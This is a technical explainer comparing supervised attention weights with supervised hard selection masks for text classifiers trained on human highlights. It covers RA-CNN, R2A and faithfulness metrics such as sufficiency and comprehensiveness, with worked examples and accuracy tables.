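# Training classifiers on human highlights: supervised attention weights compared with supervised hard selection masks

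## Two ways to train a classifier on human highlights

A text classifier assigns labels to pieces of text, such as *positive* or *negative* to a film review. It usually learns from texts that people have already labelled. Those people can also highlight the words that justify each label, and researchers call the highlighted words a human rationale. For example, an annotator who labels "Wonderfully funny despite its length" as positive would probably highlight only "Wonderfully funny".

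Training classifiers on human highlights goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They made "contrast examples" from film reviews by copying a review and deleting one highlighted phrase. They then trained a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to be more confident about each original review than about its contrast examples. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

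Gains of that kind have been hard to repeat. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, judged that later methods of training on highlights had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly, and that researchers more often claimed better explanations or greater robustness. If the aim is explanation, how the model uses the highlights matters a great deal. Attention supervision pushes a classifier's internal weights toward the highlighted words, but the classifier still processes the whole text. A select-then-predict model learns to select words like the highlighted ones and computes the label from those alone. Either system can display "Wonderfully funny" beside the label *positive*, but only with the select-then-predict model can a user conclude that the label was computed from just those words.

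### Supervising attention weights

A neural text classifier represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. An encoder then mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each vector, which gives the contextual vectors h_1, …, h_n. Soft attention combines these into one vector. The model computes a score s_i for every token, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and takes the weighted average c = Σ_i a_i h_i. Every token keeps some weight because exponentials are always positive. A final layer computes the label from c.

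Attention supervision adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_class + λ L_attention

L_class is the ordinary penalty for a wrong label, L_attention measures the distance between the attention weights and the human rationale, and λ sets how much the highlights count. The rationale has to become a set of weights first. A simple recipe spreads the weight evenly over the highlighted tokens, so for the example sentence, with the first two of five tokens highlighted, the target is q = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the model's current attention is a = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). One common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / a_i), which here comes to

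0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.11 + 0.26 = 0.37.

The unhighlighted tokens add nothing to this sum directly, but any weight they hold reduces the weight left for the highlighted tokens. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score s_i is a_i − q_i, or (−0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so a training step raises the scores of "Wonderfully" and "funny" and lowers the other three. The loss would reach zero only if the weights on "despite its length" were exactly zero, which a softmax over finite scores cannot produce.

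### Supervising a selector

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the basic select-then-predict model. A selector assigns each token a probability of selection and draws a hard mask z, a vector of zeros and ones, from those probabilities. A predictor then computes the label from the tokens with a one. The two modules train together, and in the original design they train on labels only, without any human rationales. To stop the selector from simply keeping everything, Lei and his co-authors added two penalties to the prediction error:

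λ_1 Σ_t z_t + λ_2 Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The λ_1 term penalises each selected word, and the λ_2 term penalises each switch between selected and unselected text. The λ_2 term therefore favours phrases over scattered words. For example, the mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) contains one switch, while (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) contains three.

They tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate, and compared it with a soft-attention model restricted to a similar number of top-weighted words. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the model selected were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, against 80.6% for attention. The gap was similar for palate (80.2% against 65.3%) and smaller for smell (95.1% against 88.4%). These figures measure agreement with human annotations, not whether the attention model based its ratings on its top-weighted words. Neither model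 was trained on highlights, so the results don't show how the two would compare with supervision.

Supervising the selector is a small change. Given a human rationale r, with r_i = 1 for each highlighted token, the loss becomes

L = L_class + (λ/n) Σ_i CE(r_i, p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the selector keeps token i, and CE is the binary cross-entropy: −ln p_i for a highlighted token and −ln(1 − p_i) for any other. In the version of Carton and colleagues this term replaces the penalty on length. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, kept Lei's penalties and added the new term to them.

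Suppose the selector's probabilities for the same five tokens are (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The per-token losses are 0.22, 0.36, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11, and their mean is about 0.20. If the selector keeps every token with a probability above 0.5, the predictor receives only "Wonderfully funny".

The numbers 0.37 and 0.20 are not comparable, since the two losses measure different things. Attention weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers others, whereas each selection probability can change independently. This difference matters when a text has nothing to highlight. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks, so the rationale for a harmless comment is normally empty. A selector can train on a target of all zeros, although its predictor then receives an empty text.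 Attention weights cannot all be zero, so the system's designer has to invent a target for these comments.

### Training a mask of zeros and ones

The classification loss reaches the selector only through the mask, and this creates a technical problem. Gradient-based training needs to know how a slight change in each probability would change the loss, but a slight change usually leaves a mask of zeros and ones exactly as it was. (The cross-entropy on human rationales escapes the problem, because it applies to the probabilities themselves.)

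Lei and colleagues used a method in the style of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The selector samples a few masks, and the training procedure computes the loss for each. It then estimates the gradient as the average of loss × ∂ log p(z|x)/∂θ, where p(z|x) is the probability of mask z for text x and θ are the selector's parameters. Masks with high loss become less probable relative to masks with low loss. The estimate is correct on average but can be noisy, and Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided the method in *Towards Faithful Explanations* because it can be quite unstable.

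They used the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which swaps the discrete draw for a smooth approximation. For a token with selection probability p, the procedure draws two random numbers g and g′ from a Gumbel distribution and sets

m = exp((ln p + g)/τ) / [exp((ln p + g)/τ) + exp((ln(1 − p) + g′)/τ)].

The temperature τ controls how close m comes to zero or one. Without the noise, p = 0.8 gives m = 0.8 at τ = 1, about 0.94 at τ = 0.5, and a value within a millionth of one at τ = 0.1. Gradients can flow through this formula at any positive temperature. But m is a fraction, so a nominally removed word may still pass a little of its vector to the predictor. Carton and colleagues, for instance, fed their predictor a blend of m parts of the word's own vector and 1 − m parts of the vector for a special mask token. A strictly hard mask requires rounding m to zero or one.

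In a pipeline, the selector trains on the highlights alone and the predictor trains separately on the selected text, so no gradient has to pass between them.

### Why a small attention weight can still decide the label

In a simple linear classifier, each token's vector contributes some amount to the score for *positive*, and attention multiplies that amount by the token's weight. The weight is at most one but the amount it multiplies has no limit, so an attention weight of 0.9 doesn't mean that the token is 90% of the reason for the prediction.

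Take two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and contributions of +0.5 and −8. The score is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35,

and the classifier labels the text negative. A token with a tenth of the weight has decided the sign, and a user who looks at the attention map sees nearly all of the colour on the other one. A hard mask that keeps only the first token gives +0.5, because the −8 never enters the sum.

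More attention supervision does not necessarily help. The sign in this example flips once the second token's weight drops below about 0.06, so a stronger attention loss could in principle correct it. But the classification loss keeps training the vectors at the same time. If the weight falls to 0.01 and the contribution grows to −80, the product is −0.8 again. The attention loss measures only weights, so the larger contribution does not affect it. These deliberately extreme numbers show that a token can have a small weight and still have a large influence. How often this happens in trained models is an empirical question.

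Unhighlighted words can also affect the prediction in a second way, even if their attention weights are exactly zero. Attention usually operates on contextual vectors, and the encoder has already mixed other words into them. Suppose the encoder builds the first token's contextual vector from nine-tenths of its own original vector and one-tenth of the second token's, and attention then puts a weight of 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. With the same contributions as before, the score is again 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35. The attention map perfectly matches a highlight on the first word, but the second word still decides the label. Researchers have argued at length about whether attention weights explain predictions faithfully, and DeYoung and colleagues pointed to this mixing as the likely reason they generally do not.

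### Three design choices

"Attention or mask" bundles together several decisions that a designer can take separately.

The weights can be soft or hard. A soft weight scales a token's vector down and a hard zero removes it.

The selection can also come before or after the encoder. Masking the original text keeps removed words out of every vector that the predictor computes. Applying the same mask to contextual vectors protects much less because, as the mixing example shows, the vector for "funny" may already contain information from "despite its length". A select-then-predict model therefore shows the predictor's whole input only if it masks the text before encoding. Even then, the selector computes the mask from the full text, so its choice of words may itself encode the label.

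Finally, the model may or may not train on human highlights. People easily confuse this decision with the other two. A selector trained without highlights can strictly limit the predictor's input, as in Lei's original model, while a model trained on thousands of highlights may not limit it at all. For example, in what Yue and colleagues call "supervised rationalization", one output is trained to mark the rationale tokens, with cross-entropy against the human highlights, and another to predict the label from the full text. The two outputs may share an encoder and improve each other, but the predicted label can still depend on unmarked words.

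| Model | Weights applied to the predictor's input | Where selection happens | Trained on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention baseline of Lei and colleagues | soft | after encoding | no |
| Select-then-predict model of Lei and colleagues | hard | before the predictor's encoder | no |
| Supervised version by DeYoung and colleagues | hard | before the predictor's encoder | yes |
| "Supervised rationalization" in Yue and colleagues | none | nowhere: the predictor receives the full text | yes |

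### Measuring agreement with people

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Sun (2026) keeps the same distinction in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

Overlap with human rationales is the usual proxy for a highlight's plausibility. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected tokens that people also highlighted) and recall (the share of human-highlighted tokens that the model selected). If people highlighted "Wonderfully funny" and a model selects "Wonderfully funny despite", its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. IOU F1 compares whole phrases. It divides the number of tokens that two phrases share by the number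 that they cover together, counts a match when the result exceeds 0.5, and computes F1 from the matches. In this example the ratio is 2/3, so the model's phrase counts as a match. For soft weights, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which rises when a model gives its highest scores to the tokens that people highlighted.

None of these can establish faithfulness. Comparing a highlight with one's own judgement shows whether the model chose sensible words, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject improved human decisions as evidence. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust it and make better decisions,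 although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Attention supervision uses a loss that directly rewards agreement with human rationales. High agreement after training therefore shows that the training worked, but it doesn't test whether the attention weights faithfully reflect how the classifier makes its predictions.

### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

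The standard tests of faithfulness intervene on the text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, let r be the explanation's tokens, and let x∖r be the text without them. DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Sufficiency should be low, because the explanation alone should nearly preserve the prediction. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should hurt the prediction. Suppose the model gives *positive* a probability of 0.90 for the full example sentence, 0.85 for "Wonderfully funny" and 0.40 for "despite its length". Then sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50, both good scores. Soft weights rank words rather than select them, so the benchmark takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the results. This average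 is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

The benchmark's film reviews show how far these scores can diverge from plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues applied several attribution methods to the same classifier. Its attention weights matched human rationales better (AUPRC 0.417) than the scores from LIME (0.280), which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), and the two were almost level on sufficiency.

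Human rationales do not reliably pass the tests either. Carton and colleagues ran the tests on six datasets with four kinds of model. On five of the datasets, human rationales did worse on sufficiency with RoBERTa, a strong pretrained language model, than with logistic regression or random forests. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator had highlighted only one of two insulting passages. That passage alone left the model's confidence unchanged, which is perfect sufficiency, but deleting it lowered the confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult remained. The annotator was right that the passage justified the label, but the passage was redundant. Jacovi and Goldberg say such tests assume that different parts of a text contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse.

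The same study found a case where the sufficiency score was misleading because the model predicts "harmless" even for an empty text. The model labelled "makes sense . have a good one ." as harmless, and the human rationale was empty, so sufficiency looked excellent. To correct for this, the study compares each score with the "null difference", the fall in probability between the full text and no text.

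The most serious objection to these tests is that they feed fragments to a classifier trained on complete sentences. In the film-review data, where reviews average 774 words, keeping only the human rationale leaves about 82 words of disconnected phrases. If confidence drops, the model may have lost evidence it needed, or it may be responding erratically to a kind of text that was not in its training data. Zaidan and colleagues noticed in 2007 that deleting a phrase can leave an ungrammatical sentence and cause problems for software that has to parse it. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) states that it is unclear whether such tests measure how informative the words are or merely how robust the model is to unnatural inputs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same problem for sufficiency.

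In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton and colleagues trained BERT, another pretrained language model, on full texts and tested it on human rationales alone. They hid the other words either by deleting them or by replacing them with the mask token. The rationale words were the same in both conditions, but replacement gave lower accuracy than deletion on all three datasets. After further training on a mixture of full and reduced texts, the two methods gave nearly identical results. At least part of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar input, not from the value of the highlights.

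Select-then-predict models suffer less from this in the sufficiency test because their predictor is trained on selected text. DeYoung and colleagues treated hard selection as faithful by construction, so for those models they reported only how well the highlights agreed with people's. Jacovi and Goldberg object to such exemptions, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability needs testing like any other. Both positions have some merit. If the selector and predictor are independent, a condition DeYoung and colleagues note, the construction guarantees that the predictor saw only the selected words, but it doesn't explain why the selector chose them.

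*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of these tests that hides a random part of each token's vector instead of the whole token. In the sufficiency test, a token with an importance score of 0.9 keeps about nine-tenths of its vector's entries and a token with a score of 0.1 keeps about one-tenth, so the altered text stays closer to the original. Sun lists this version alongside a normalised AOPC for comparing models, but still recommends treating all such scores as specific diagnostic tests, because each may shift the input distribution, remove useful context or detect only one kind of dependence between explanation and prediction.

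## The rationale-augmented convolutional network and its human judges

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) introduced RA-CNN, which Zhang, Marshall and Wallace described as the first neural text classifier to learn from human rationales. The model estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale and gives likelier sentences more weight when it computes the label. They called this a supervised form of attention, which was the first clear statement of that idea. Their claim that the highest-scoring sentences are "by construction" the ones that most influenced the label doesn't follow from their formulas.

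### From sentence scores to a document label

RA-CNN starts with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short word patterns. Each word becomes a vector, and a filter of height 3 computes a score for every run of three consecutive words. The network sets negative scores to zero and keeps only each filter's highest score in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues used 20 filters for each of the heights 3, 4 and 5, so the vector x_j for sentence j contains 60 scores. The network encodes each sentence separately, so x_j contains no information from the rest of the document.

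A sentence classifier then estimates whether each sentence is a positive rationale (one that annotators highlighted in a positive document), a negative rationale or neutral. With one weight vector w_k for each class k, the probability is

p_j(k) = exp(w_k · x_j) / Σ_l exp(w_l · x_j)

A simpler version with only two classes, rationale and non-rationale, did not perform as well.

The larger of the two rationale probabilities becomes the sentence's weight, m_j = max(p_j(pos), p_j(neg)), and the document vector is the weighted sum

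D = Σ_j m_j x_j

A second classifier, with its own weight vectors v_k, computes the label from D:

p(label k) = exp(v_k · D) / Σ_l exp(v_l · D)

Suppose a review has three sentences. The first is a positive rationale with probability 0.85, the second is a negative rationale with probability 0.70, and the third is almost certainly neutral, with 0.06 as the larger of its two rationale probabilities. Then D = 0.85x_1 + 0.70x_2 + 0.06x_3. The weights add up to 1.61 rather than 1, so this is not soft attention in the strict sense. Taking the maximum also discards whether each rationale was positive or negative, so the final classifier has to recover from x_2 that the second sentence was negative.

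Training has two stages. The first fits the word vectors, the filters and the sentence classifier to the human rationales. Nearly all sentences are neutral, so Zhang and colleagues downsampled them until the three classes were equally common. The second stage fits the final classifier to the document labels and keeps adjusting the word vectors and filters, while the w_k stay fixed. Alternating between the two tasks worked badly. The second stage has no penalty for disagreeing with the annotators, and the sentence probabilities depend on the filters, so the sentence weights can drift away from the human rationales.

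### The unsupervised version

To see whether the rationales helped, Zhang and colleagues built AT-CNN, which learns its sentence weights from document labels alone. It passes each sentence vector through a small extra layer and compares the result with a learned context vector c:

u_j = tanh(W x_j + b)

a_j = exp(c · u_j) / Σ_l exp(c · u_l)

D = Σ_j a_j x_j

AT-CNN's weights sum to one, so its document vector is an average, whereas RA-CNN's grows with the number of likely rationales. RA-CNN also gets an extra stage of training for its word vectors and filters. The models therefore differ in more than the source of their weights, and any of these differences could explain a gain in accuracy.

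The paper's conclusion proposes keeping AT-CNN's attention and adding a loss whenever its weights disagree with the human rationales, which is how later systems supervise attention.

### Accuracy

Four of the five datasets contain full-text reports of clinical trials, which the models classify by their risk of bias. Each of the four covers one question: whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether it concealed upcoming assignments, whether it kept participants and staff unaware of who received which treatment, or whether it kept the people who measured the outcomes unaware of this. The fifth dataset contains 1,800 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. A review has about 33 sentences, of which 8 are rationales on average. A trial report has about 300 sentences and, depending on the question, an average of 0.15 to 0.31 rationales.

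The clinical rationales are also noisier. According to *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019), they come from quotations that reviewers had recorded in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. Software matched these quotations to the articles, but imperfect transcription and text extraction from PDF files introduced errors.

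The table gives accuracy in per cent. SVM stands for support vector machine, and Doc-CNN adds up the sentence vectors without weights.

| Model | Random assignment | Concealment | Blinding of participants and staff | Blinding of outcome assessors | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram SVM | 74.82 | 73.62 | 75.13 | 67.29 | 86.94 |
| SVM with rationales (method of Zaidan and colleagues) | 72.54 | 74.11 | 75.15 | 66.29 | 88.89 |
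| Multi-task SVM with rationales | 76.15 | 74.03 | 76.33 | 67.50 | not tested |
| Plain CNN | 72.50 | 72.16 | 75.03 | 63.76 | 85.59 |
| Doc-CNN | 72.60 | 72.92 | 74.24 | 63.64 | 87.14 |
| AT-CNN | 74.14 | 73.66 | 74.29 | 63.34 | 86.69 |
| RA-CNN | 77.42 | 76.14 | 76.47 | 69.67 | 90.43 |

RA-CNN has the highest average score on all five datasets and beats AT-CNN by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Its lead is less certain for the blinding of participants and staff, where it scored between 76.15 and 76.75 over five repetitions, a range that includes the multi-task SVM's 76.33. AT-CNN, which uses attention without rationales, was a weak baseline. On two datasets it scored slightly lower than Doc-CNN, which has no sentence weights.

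More recent work with other models has found smaller and less consistent gains. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) concludes that rationales may not consistently improve performance, though they can make explanations more plausible. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), attention supervision had a modest effect on accuracy that varied with the model's architecture.

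### Do the top sentences decide the label?

Zhang and colleagues supported their "by construction" claim with examples. In one, RA-CNN correctly classified a trial as being at low risk of bias and extracted the sentence "The study was performed double blind". They did not remove sentences to see whether the label changed.

The architecture does give them part of what they claim. Because the network encodes sentences separately, a highlighted sentence can't carry hidden information from an unhighlighted one. The effect of each sentence is even possible to calculate exactly. RA-CNN labels a document positive when (v_pos − v_neg) · D is above zero, and substituting the formula for D gives

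Σ_j m_j × [(v_pos − v_neg) · x_j]

Each sentence contributes the product of its weight and the bracketed term, so, as with word-level attention, a high weight does not guarantee a large influence. The displayed explanation ranks sentences by rationale probability and leaves out the bracketed term.

In a long document, many small contributions can also outweigh those of the highlighted sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that the top three sentences of a 300-sentence trial report each have a weight of 0.95 and a bracketed term of +1, for a total of 2.85. If the other 297 each have a weight of 0.05 and a bracketed term of −0.2, they contribute −2.97 and the label flips. RA-CNN has no mechanism to prevent this, since its weights need not sum to one.

 

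The balanced training sample probably makes this worse. Two-thirds of its sentences were rationales, compared with about one in a thousand in the trial reports, so the sentence classifier is likely to overestimate how many ordinary sentences are rationales.

The paper also gives two versions of its claim, which can select different sentences. One ranks sentences by their probability of supporting the predicted label, the other by the larger of their positive- and negative-rationale probabilities. If a review labelled positive contains a harsh sentence with a negative-rationale probability of 0.9, the first version would pass over it and the second might rank it first. Ranking by the full product would have avoided the problem, and the model already computes everything needed to do so.

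How much attention weights mislead in practice depends on how much the vectors vary in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this in BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, which would leave many rankings intact. But the tokens that separate text segments had large attention weights and short vectors, so they contributed little. RA-CNN's vectors could vary because the network keeps each filter's highest score, so adding words to the end of a sentence can raise its scores but never lower them.

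Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a removal test on models with unsupervised attention that use AT-CNN's attention formula over sentences. They set the weight of the highest-weighted sentence to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the label changed, then did the same for a random sentence. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Redundant evidence explains some of this. Attention weights ranked importance better in models without an encoder that mixes context. This is mildly encouraging for AT-CNN, which encodes each sentence separately.

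RA-CNN falls between the two approaches, which has also led to inconsistent classification. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, a 2024 survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, lists Zhang's original RA-CNN among models that produce an explanation first and then use it as the classifier's input. It lists a later replication among models that explain while classifying. The second description fits better because RA-CNN's final classifier receives a sum over the whole document.

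### Which highlights people preferred

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) ran that replication in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, training both models on the 1,800 annotated film reviews and testing them on the remaining 200. RA-CNN reached 90.0% accuracy and AT-CNN 88.5%, a difference of three reviews. They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the explanations.

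Each worker saw a review's label and two copies of the review, in random order. One copy highlighted the three sentences with the largest weights in RA-CNN, and the other highlighted the top three from AT-CNN. The worker chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or "equal", and briefly explained the choice. Strout and colleagues used only the 166 reviews that both models had classified correctly. They discarded answers from workers who failed a control question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree on each review.

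| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-CNN against AT-CNN | 43.47% | 20.48% | 36.14% |
| AT-CNN against random sentences | 57.23% | 15.66% | 27.12% |

In the first comparison, RA-CNN won about 72 reviews and AT-CNN 34. Strout and colleagues report no significance test, but if workers had no preference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Still, RA-CNN won fewer than half of all reviews, because ties were common.

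The examples suggest that people preferred RA-CNN because it had learned to find opinions like those the annotators had highlighted. For one positive review, RA-CNN's top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while AT-CNN's described the constraints of New York society in the film's plot.

### Preference and use

The workers judged whether RA-CNN's highlights were plausible, not whether they were faithful to how the model chose its labels. If the same highlights had been shown with labels from an unrelated classifier that gave the same answers on those 166 reviews, the workers would have seen identical pages, even though the highlights would have played no part in producing the labels.

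AT-CNN gave high weights to plot sentences, yet it was nearly as accurate as RA-CNN. Either plot descriptions contain useful cues that people overlook, or AT-CNN found its evidence in sentences with lower weights. Its strange highlights would be faithful only in the first case. A preference study can't distinguish the two cases, which requires tests that change the text or the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite the study as a case in which plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They describe the explanations as text generated after the fact, which is inaccurate for RA-CNN because its sentence scores enter the computation, but their conclusion holds. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences, as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending. Improving one property also does not necessarily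 improve the other. Sun compared three types of highlight explanation and found that the type that did best on most measures had a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

Strout and colleagues noticed a related problem in reviews that both models misclassified: RA-CNN's highlights tended to support the wrong label, while AT-CNN's more often supported the correct one. Judging by their accuracy figures, there were only nine such reviews, and they call the analysis too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, the RA-CNN highlights that people preferred when predictions were correct would also make errors harder to notice.

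### RA-CNN in practical use

RobotReviewer, a tool that suggests risk-of-bias judgements and highlights supporting text in trial reports, combines RA-CNN with the multi-task SVM. Soboczenski and colleagues asked 41 volunteers, most of them experienced in systematic reviews, to assess four articles each, two with the tool's suggestions and two without. Participants took about 25% less time with the suggestions, after adjustment for differences between participants.

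The volunteers kept 301 of the tool's 328 judgements but only 202 of its 328 sets of highlights, so in at least 99 cases they changed the highlights and kept the judgement. Their edits indicate what evidence they thought the assessment should cite, which may differ from the evidence the tool had used.

One participant warned that reviewers might look only at the suggested text. Soboczenski and colleagues found little sign of this, since assisted assessments still took more than 12 minutes on average. A reviewer who read only the suggested text would be checking a few sentences, while RA-CNN's part of the judgement came from a sum over every sentence in the article.

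## Learning to turn highlights into attention weights

RA-CNN learns its weights from highlights that give every marked sentence the same value. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that such highlights make poor targets for attention, because some highlighted words matter much more to a model than others. Their system, R2A ("rationale to attention"), learns to convert human highlights into uneven attention weights. They then trained a classifier with only 200 labelled examples to match those weights. The converted weights gave higher accuracy than raw highlights on all six tasks they tried. They did not measure whether the classifier's attention was faithful.

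### The case against raw highlights

In one hotel review, the highlighted evidence about cleanliness was "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". If every highlighted word gets an equal share of the target attention, "but" counts as much as "clean". Bao and colleagues add that annotators disagree about what to highlight and don't have a particular model in mind, whereas attention weights depend on the model's architecture. Carton and colleagues later used hard masks to show that highlighted tokens differ in how useful they are to a model.

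To test the argument, they trained classifiers on large sets of labelled hotel reviews, from 14,472 reviews for location to 150,098 for cleanliness. They then used these classifiers' attention, which they called "oracle" attention, as the target for new classifiers with only 200 labelled reviews. The new classifiers' average accuracy was 89.98%, compared with 85.22% when human highlights were the target.

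The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven weights, because oracle attention also carries information from thousands of extra labels. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) came closer to isolating it by training "student" models to imitate a "teacher" classifier of film reviews, with the teacher's attention as an extra target. With 500 examples, students given the teacher's full attention weights scored 0.9 points higher than students given a version that kept only the top 10% of tokens, but with 2,000 examples the difference was 0.1. Uneven weights may therefore help a little when examples are scarce, but most of the oracle's 4.8-point advantage probably came from which words it selected.

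Raw highlights can also work well as targets. When Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on 600 of the film reviews that Zaidan's team had annotated, supervising attention with the human highlights raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain fell to 2.9 points. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* used binary highlights as attention targets on a wider range of tasks and models, with inconsistent results.

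### How R2A learns the conversion

Suppose a designer has many labelled beer reviews but only 200 labelled and highlighted hotel reviews, plus a supply of unlabelled ones. R2A learns from the beer reviews how attention relates to highlights, then applies the same relation to the hotel reviews. Its training loss has four terms:

L = L_lbl + λ_att L_att + λ_lm L_lm + λ_wd L_wd

L_lbl is the error in predicting the beer ratings, and is meant to produce good attention on the source tasks, which have many labels. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text forwards and backwards to produce contextual vectors. All the beer tasks share this encoder, but each has its own attention weights (computed with AT-CNN's formula, applied to words) and its own final classifier.

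L_lm and L_wd prepare the encoder for hotel reviews. L_lm is a language-modelling loss that trains the model to predict each word in beer and hotel reviews from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. This keeps the encoder general enough to represent both kinds of review.

L_wd makes the two kinds of review hard to tell apart. A linear layer transforms each word's vector, and the vectors of the first and last words, joined together, stand for the whole review. A second network, the critic, gives each review v a score f(v) and tries to separate the average scores of the two domains:

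L_wd = max over f of { average f(v) for beer − average f(v) for hotels }

The maximum is taken only over functions whose scores change at a limited rate, since otherwise the gap could be arbitrarily large. This maximum equals the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap and the encoder to narrow it. Without this kind of alignment, the conversion from highlights to attention weights might depend on features that only beer reviews have.

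L_att trains the conversion itself. For each word, a second LSTM receives the transformed vector, a zero or one for the highlight, and the frequency with which annotators (or, on the beer tasks, a machine) highlighted that word elsewhere in the task. From these it predicts attention weights b, and the loss compares them with the weights a that the beer classifier learned:

L_att = max(0, 1 − cos(a, b) − 0.1)

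Here cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they give weight to entirely different words. The loss is zero once the similarity reaches 0.9. For example, suppose the learned attention on "Wonderfully funny despite its length" is (0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01). An equal split over the two highlighted words has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to it, so the loss would be 0.03. Shifting some of the split's weight from "Wonderfully" to "funny" would bring the loss to zero.

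Bao and colleagues used Lei's select-then-predict model to generate highlights for tens of thousands of beer reviews because no human highlights existed at that scale. R2A therefore learns to convert machine highlights into attention weights and then applies that conversion to human highlights. The two kinds of highlights may differ systematically, since the selector chose words that were sufficient for a model's prediction, and the paper includes no test of how much this matters.

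After training, R2A converts the highlights on the 200 hotel reviews into attention targets. A new classifier, which starts from R2A's encoder, then trains with the loss

L_target = L_lbl,target + λ L_att,target

where the first term penalises wrong labels and the second is the cosine distance between the classifier's own attention and R2A's. At test time the classifier receives only the review. R2A and the highlights play no further part.

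### Accuracy with 200 examples

Bao and colleagues tried two kinds of transfer. In the easier one, two aspects of beer (from look, aroma and palate) were the source tasks and the remaining aspect was the target. They dropped L_wd here because the source and target tasks both use beer reviews, and they added a penalty for straying too far from the human highlights. In the harder one, all three beer aspects were source tasks and the targets were the location, cleanliness and service of hotels. Each target task had 100 positive and 100 negative training reviews. Five students highlighted these reviews, typically marking 13 to 21 words in a review of 125 to 157 words.

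The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two attention baselines start from the same pretrained encoder as the R2A classifier. One trains on labels alone and the other uses raw highlights as attention targets. The SVM and RA-CNN do not use the source tasks. The table omits a plain SVM without highlights, which was never the best baseline. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of the best baseline's errors that R2A removed.

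| Target task | SVM with rationales | RA-CNN | Attention, labels only | Attention, raw highlights | R2A | Oracle attention | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer look | 74.83 | 74.94 | 72.75 | 76.41 | 79.53 | 80.29 | 13.2% |
| Beer aroma | 69.23 | 67.55 | 69.92 | 76.45 | 77.94 | 78.11 | 6.3% |
| Beer palate | 67.82 | 65.72 | 74.66 | 73.40 | 75.24 | 75.50 | 2.3% |
| Hotel location | 79.09 | 79.28 | 80.42 | 82.10 | 84.52 | 85.43 | 13.5% |
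| Hotel cleanliness | 86.68 | 89.01 | 86.95 | 87.15 | 90.66 | 92.09 | 15.0% |
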